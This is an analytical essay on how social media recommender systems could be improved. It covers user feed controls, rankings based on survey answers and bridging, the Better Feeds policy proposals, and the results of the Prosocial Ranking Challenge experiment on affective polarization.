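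Supporters of the switch can reply that it protects the people who want it, however few they are. If 3% of 45 million users turned profiling off, that would be 1.35 million people. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal made a similar argument about the users still waiting for Meta's changes, who were a small percentage but a significant number. It also treated the choice of feed as part of the freedom to gather information, and such a right still holds when most people don't use it.

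This seems a good answer if the aim is to protect individual choice. It works less well if the aim is to reduce the harm a recommender does across a society. A person who switches profiling off still sees what friends with profiled feeds share and, as the X experiment suggests, may switch too late to undo the algorithm's influence. Stray's argument about low use concerns these wider harms, so he can accept the reply and still say that a platform's default settings matter more. (The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* report makes recommendations on both choices and defaults.)

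### Better controls

Stray and colleagues call existing controls "remarkably sparse and slow to develop" and think under-investment is partly to blame. One improvement they favour is a preview that highlights the posts a new setting would add to or remove from the feed, so that the user can see at once what a setting such as "less football" means.

Choi and Chandrasekharan tested something similar in 2025 with Pilot, a set of controls for Bluesky. Users choose which feeds to draw posts from, filter the posts by keyword or author, and decide how to sort them. While the controls are open, users can click on a highlighted word or name in a post to filter or re-rank by it, and can refresh the feed to see the result. One of the sorting methods gives each post a score:

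priority = W − log(2 + age in hours)

W is the total weight the user has given to the keywords and authors in the post. With no weights, the feed is chronological. If the logarithm is natural, a post with a weight of 1 that is about three and a half hours old ranks equally with a new post that has no weight. With a weight of 5, the older post can be 12 days old. Users would be unlikely to guess this. Participants had less trouble with filters than with weights, which some found hard to set. Two tried values of 50 or 10,000 to see what would happen.

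All seven participants said Pilot gave them a greater sense of agency, and several said seeing their changes take effect encouraged them to continue. This is promising evidence about design, but the sample was very small, and six of the seven worked or studied in science and technology. An interviewer also taught each participant to use the tool in a session of about an hour. The study therefore cannot show how many people would use Pilot unprompted. One participant had known that Bluesky allowed custom feeds but had never tried to make one, because the option felt invisible.

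Typing a request may be easier than setting weights. The newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion describes a Threads test in which users post requests such as "show me more about climate", and a similar experiment at YouTube. It also cites a 2025 study, CTRL-Rec, in which people who typed requests reported more satisfaction and control than people who had only menus or sliders. The newsletter presents such findings as evidence against the view that users won't bother with controls. The findings do suggest that plain language makes controls easier to understand, but people who like a tool they are given in a study might never look for it in an app.

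Stray and his co-authors expect that most users will never change a default setting, so they also want platforms to learn from what people do anyway. Their main example is a "respect" button beside a post. People would press it to communicate with the author, and the recommender would learn which posts they respect as well as which they like. Even a control that few people use can provide useful data. Smitha Milli and colleagues took Twitter users' rare clicks on "see less often" to mean that a post had no value to them, and used those clicks to estimate how much value to attach to common actions such as likes and shares.

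The Pilot study gives a reason to doubt buttons that serve two purposes. One participant liked being able to remove an author from the feed without blocking them and "looking mean". Choi and Chandrasekharan recommend keeping social gestures separate from instructions to the recommender, and cite research in which people avoided opening friends' TikTok videos for fear of changing their own recommendations. A "respect" button would combine the two, so someone who admired an opponent's argument might hesitate to press it if they expected to be shown more posts like it.

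## What Stray and his co-authors propose instead

Stray mainly proposes changing what recommender systems optimize for. A click or a comment shows that a post got a reaction, but not what the reader thought of it afterwards. He told Justin Hendrix in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that the simplest way to find out is to ask, and that platforms can build the answers into their ranking.

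### Predicting survey answers

A platform picks a small random sample of the posts people see and adds a question, such as whether the post was worth their time. It trains a model on the answers and on data about the posts, the readers and their past behaviour. The model can then estimate how any user would answer about any post, even if that user has never seen a survey. The platform adds this estimate to the post's score, just as it adds a predicted like. Stray conceded to Hendrix that guessing people's answers to questions nobody has asked them "sounds ridiculous". But it uses the same technology as guessing whether they will click.

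Suppose a platform gives comments a weight of 5 and likes a weight of 1. A reader has a 10% chance of commenting on post A and a 5% chance of liking it. For post B the chances are 2% and 12%.

Post A: 5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.55

Post B: 5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.12 = 0.22

Post A ranks higher, perhaps because it starts arguments. Suppose the model also estimates a 30% chance that the reader would call A worth their time and an 80% chance for B. If the platform adds these estimates to the posts' scores with a weight of 1, A scores 0.85 and B scores 1.02, so B ranks higher. With a weight of 0.5, A stays ahead, 0.70 to 0.62. A company can therefore truthfully say it uses surveys while giving them too little weight to change much.

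Surveys partly avoid the problem that few people use controls, because the platform asks a random sample of users and applies what it learns to everyone. Much of what outsiders know about how well this works comes from a day-long workshop where Stray and other researchers shared knowledge with staff from seven platforms. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that five of the seven already used such surveys. One platform said its predictions of users' survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, and so accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions are a poor guide to any single post, but they can still help when a platform ranks hundreds of posts for each user.

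The wording of the question also matters. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly flattering options, up to "absolutely outstanding". Some evidence suggests that using the answers in ranking improves a feed. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models predicted whether users would keep coming back, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

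### Quality scores and bridging

Platforms can also score a post's quality without considering who is reading it, for instance by detecting clickbait or spam. Facebook once removed many of these quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was slightly more active than other users, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of a comparison group within three months. The experiments that platforms use to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so a test of the usual length could have favoured the worse feed at either company.

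Another signal of quality is who likes a post. Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on both sides of a divide value, or content with qualities thought to ease the divide. Stray thinks a news article that Republicans love and Democrats hate is probably worse for society than one that both consider pretty good. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that those with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. X's Community Notes, in which users write corrections to posts, likewise favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

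### The *Better Feeds* proposals

Platforms already use some of these signals, but outsiders can rarely tell how much they count. In March 2025 Stray and Thorburn were among the authors of the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a guide for lawmakers and product designers. It calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological or non-personalised ones a "false choice", and proposes that platforms must:

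- disclose the data their recommenders use and the weight each input gets, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics by which they judge their product teams
- offer an easily accessible choice of recommenders, at least one of them built for long-term value, and honour users' preferences about what to recommend and what to block
- run holdout experiments of 12 months or more, publish the overall results and let an independent party audit them.

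The demand to know how companies judge their product teams matters because engineers who are rewarded for raising this quarter's viewing time will look for ways to raise it, whatever the company says about long-term value. In *Fixing the Feeds*, Cooper and Arnao (2025), who both work at the institute, explain that platforms' existing disclosures do not describe how the companies evaluate success. Cooper and Arnao describe long-term value as serving people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. Each platform would choose its own way to measure this, so a company could count daily visits as proof of value even though they may only be a habit. Publishing the measure would let critics object to it, but would not stop the company from using it.

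A holdout experiment withholds design changes from some users for a long time and compares those users with everyone else. If a year of changes has raised clicks but left people less satisfied, the comparison should show it. Facebook's experience suggests that even 12 months may sometimes be too short, since the known results are a gain after one month and a loss after two years.

Offering a choice of recommenders has a limited effect if few people change their settings, as Stray himself points out. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. The guide's core proposals change the default only for minors. Its additional global proposals include a default built for long-term value for everyone, which Cooper and Arnao say may be more feasible outside the United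 States because of legal differences. They also warn that American courts might not uphold even the core proposals, given the First Amendment's protection of speech and the immunity that Section 230 gives platforms. Under the core proposals, American adults could choose a better feed, but most would probably keep the old one.

For minors, the default must support long-term value, and a platform that knows too little about what that means for them must use a non-personalised feed. This fallback makes sense as a precaution, and it gives companies a reason to study what benefits young users. But it fits awkwardly with the phrase "false choice", because if many platforms lack that evidence, many teenagers would get the kind of feed that the authors think policymakers rely on too readily.

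### Testing five new rankings

Stray also wanted to know whether a better ranking could change people's attitudes. Existing evidence was discouraging. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically moved broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In January 2024, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, from Stray's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, invited researchers to submit new ranking algorithms for $60,000 in prizes. An experiment then included three of the entries and two rankings added by the organisers, partly funded by Google's Jigsaw unit.

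In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 US desktop users to a control group or one of five rankers. They did not need the platforms' cooperation because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts Facebook, X or Reddit was about to show them. The extension sent the text to a research server, which returned an altered feed. The control group's posts were also sent to the server and came back unchanged after the same delay, so slower loading could not explain any differences between the groups.

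The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the presidential election. Two rankers started in early September and the other three in October, so people had used them for about three to four months when they took the final survey in January. In the table, a dagger marks results significant at the 5% level. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and a negative number for experience means people reported a worse experience.

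| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy expectations, such as a Democrat taking a conservative position | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.36† |
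| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51† |
| Add News | Added reliable news from across the political spectrum, up to 15% of posts | −0.044† | −0.068† | +0.19 |
| All five pooled | | −0.027† | −0.038† | +0.32† |

The index of affective polarization combined how warmly people felt toward each party with how comfortable they were having friends from it. The pooled reduction of 0.027 standard deviations is small, and its margin of error runs from almost zero to about 0.05. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. This narrowing is significant only at the looser 10% level. About half of the overall change came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which some people would not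 call an improvement.

Two of the five rankers each reduced polarization significantly, but the experiment was too small to show that they worked better than the other three. People became slightly more trusting of others in general. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The result for news knowledge surprised them, because they had designed Add News to inform people.

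### Time and enjoyment

On average, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes per day on Facebook (roughly 7%) and 0.20 fewer on Reddit (11%), but 0.32 more on X (11%). The percentages are this large because participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site on their computers. Stray has written that the team does not know why X differed. These pooled figures may mostly describe the two Uprank Bridging rankers. They are almost identical to the figures for those two alone, while a simple average of all five rankers gives a rise on X of only about 0.13 minutes.

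Stray concludes that platforms can reduce polarization without reducing engagement, and that they have not yet found the best balance between profit and public benefit. The results for X support him. The ranker Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization, raised time on X and did not significantly worsen people's experience. The results for Facebook were less favorable, since most of the rankers cut the time people spent there. But the loss of about 7% was smaller than the fall of about a fifth under Meta's chronological feed, though the Meta study was not limited to desktop use.

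The survey asked whether people had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, or seen things that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. The decline in reported experience came mostly from two rankers, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, which both inserted posts from accounts people did not follow. Stray suggests that more news about the other side may be "a downer", and that the team had no chance to refine the rankers with users first.

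Two of Stray's proposals can conflict, because a ranking based on "worth your time" surveys serves readers' own judgement, while bridging serves a social goal and may produce a feed they don't enjoy. The Add News ranker had the largest estimated effect on polarization and the largest decline in user experience. A platform following *Better Feeds* would have to decide whether that ranker supported long-term value to users, and its users might well say no. The experiment did not test rankings based on predicted survey answers, so the evidence for those still comes from the platforms.

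### Is the effect too small to matter?

Writing for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray accepts that the effect is small but says it is in line with similar experiments. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move polarizing posts down in people's X feeds, and after ten days the gap in warmth narrowed by 2.1 points. In an earlier study by Levy, people subscribed to news outlets from the other side on Facebook, and the gap narrowed by 0.96 points. One-off exercises, such as watching a video or talking to an opponent, narrow the gap more at first, by an average of 5.4 points, but their effect wears off, while a ranking keeps working for as long as the platform uses it. Stray also notes that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so a fall of 1.5 points would undo about two and a half years of growth.

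He expects larger effects if a platform made the change for everyone. His most convincing reason is that the extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People could take part if as little as 30% of their social media use was on a computer, so many participants probably saw mostly unaltered posts. He also expects that a platform-wide change would affect what users share and what creators make.

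Creators could also adapt in ways that weaken the effect. The team dropped a classifier for "nuance" after finding that it mostly detected long comments. If a live platform had used it, people could have gained reach by padding their comments.

The experiment did not include a chronological feed. Adding a real one would have been difficult with this method, since the extension mainly worked with the first few dozen posts that each platform had chosen. Sorting those by date would still have kept the platform's selection.

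### Who decides what is prosocial?

The rankings are no more neutral than chronological order. A ranker that demotes moral outrage will also demote outrage at a real injustice. Challenging Stereotypes excluded strongly partisan posts from both sides and very pessimistic ones. Diverse Approval used a language model to guess how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post, and a post needed at least 3 out of 5 from each. The team did not systematically check these guesses against real people's opinions. The score left out the views of people who identify with neither party, and a post about a problem that affects only a small minority might fail even if it was accurate and important.

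Stray and colleagues reply that they want conflict to become more constructive, not "to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus". They measured polarization with established survey questions. When Hendrix raised the charge of social engineering, Stray's co-author Ravi Iyer answered that "not making a choice is still a choice", and that ranking political and health posts by engagement is not the natural state of things. His answer does not settle whether researchers or companies should choose a society's idea of constructive debate, particularly if users cannot see or refuse the choice.

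Stray's next project is GreenEarth, free and open software for AI-driven recommenders on the AT Protocol, the open system that Bluesky runs on. Members of the Challenge team are building it so that users can choose prosocial feeds and make their own. Bluesky suits this because anyone can run a feed there and offer it to others. Willison (2026), in *Serving the For You feed*, reports that one volunteer was serving a feed to about 72,000 people from a gaming PC in a living room.

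In September 2026 Stray and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, presented MySky, a Bluesky feed that grew out of the Challenge and that users can inspect and adjust (DiResta and Kramer, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, 2026). It gathers posts from the people a user follows, posts those people have liked and popular posts from elsewhere, and ranks them partly by whether they seem constructive. Angry posts can count as constructive if they help people relate across a disagreement (Tech and Social Cohesion, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*, 2026). More than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August. All of them chose it, so their reactions will be weak evidence of how such a feed would do as a platform's default.
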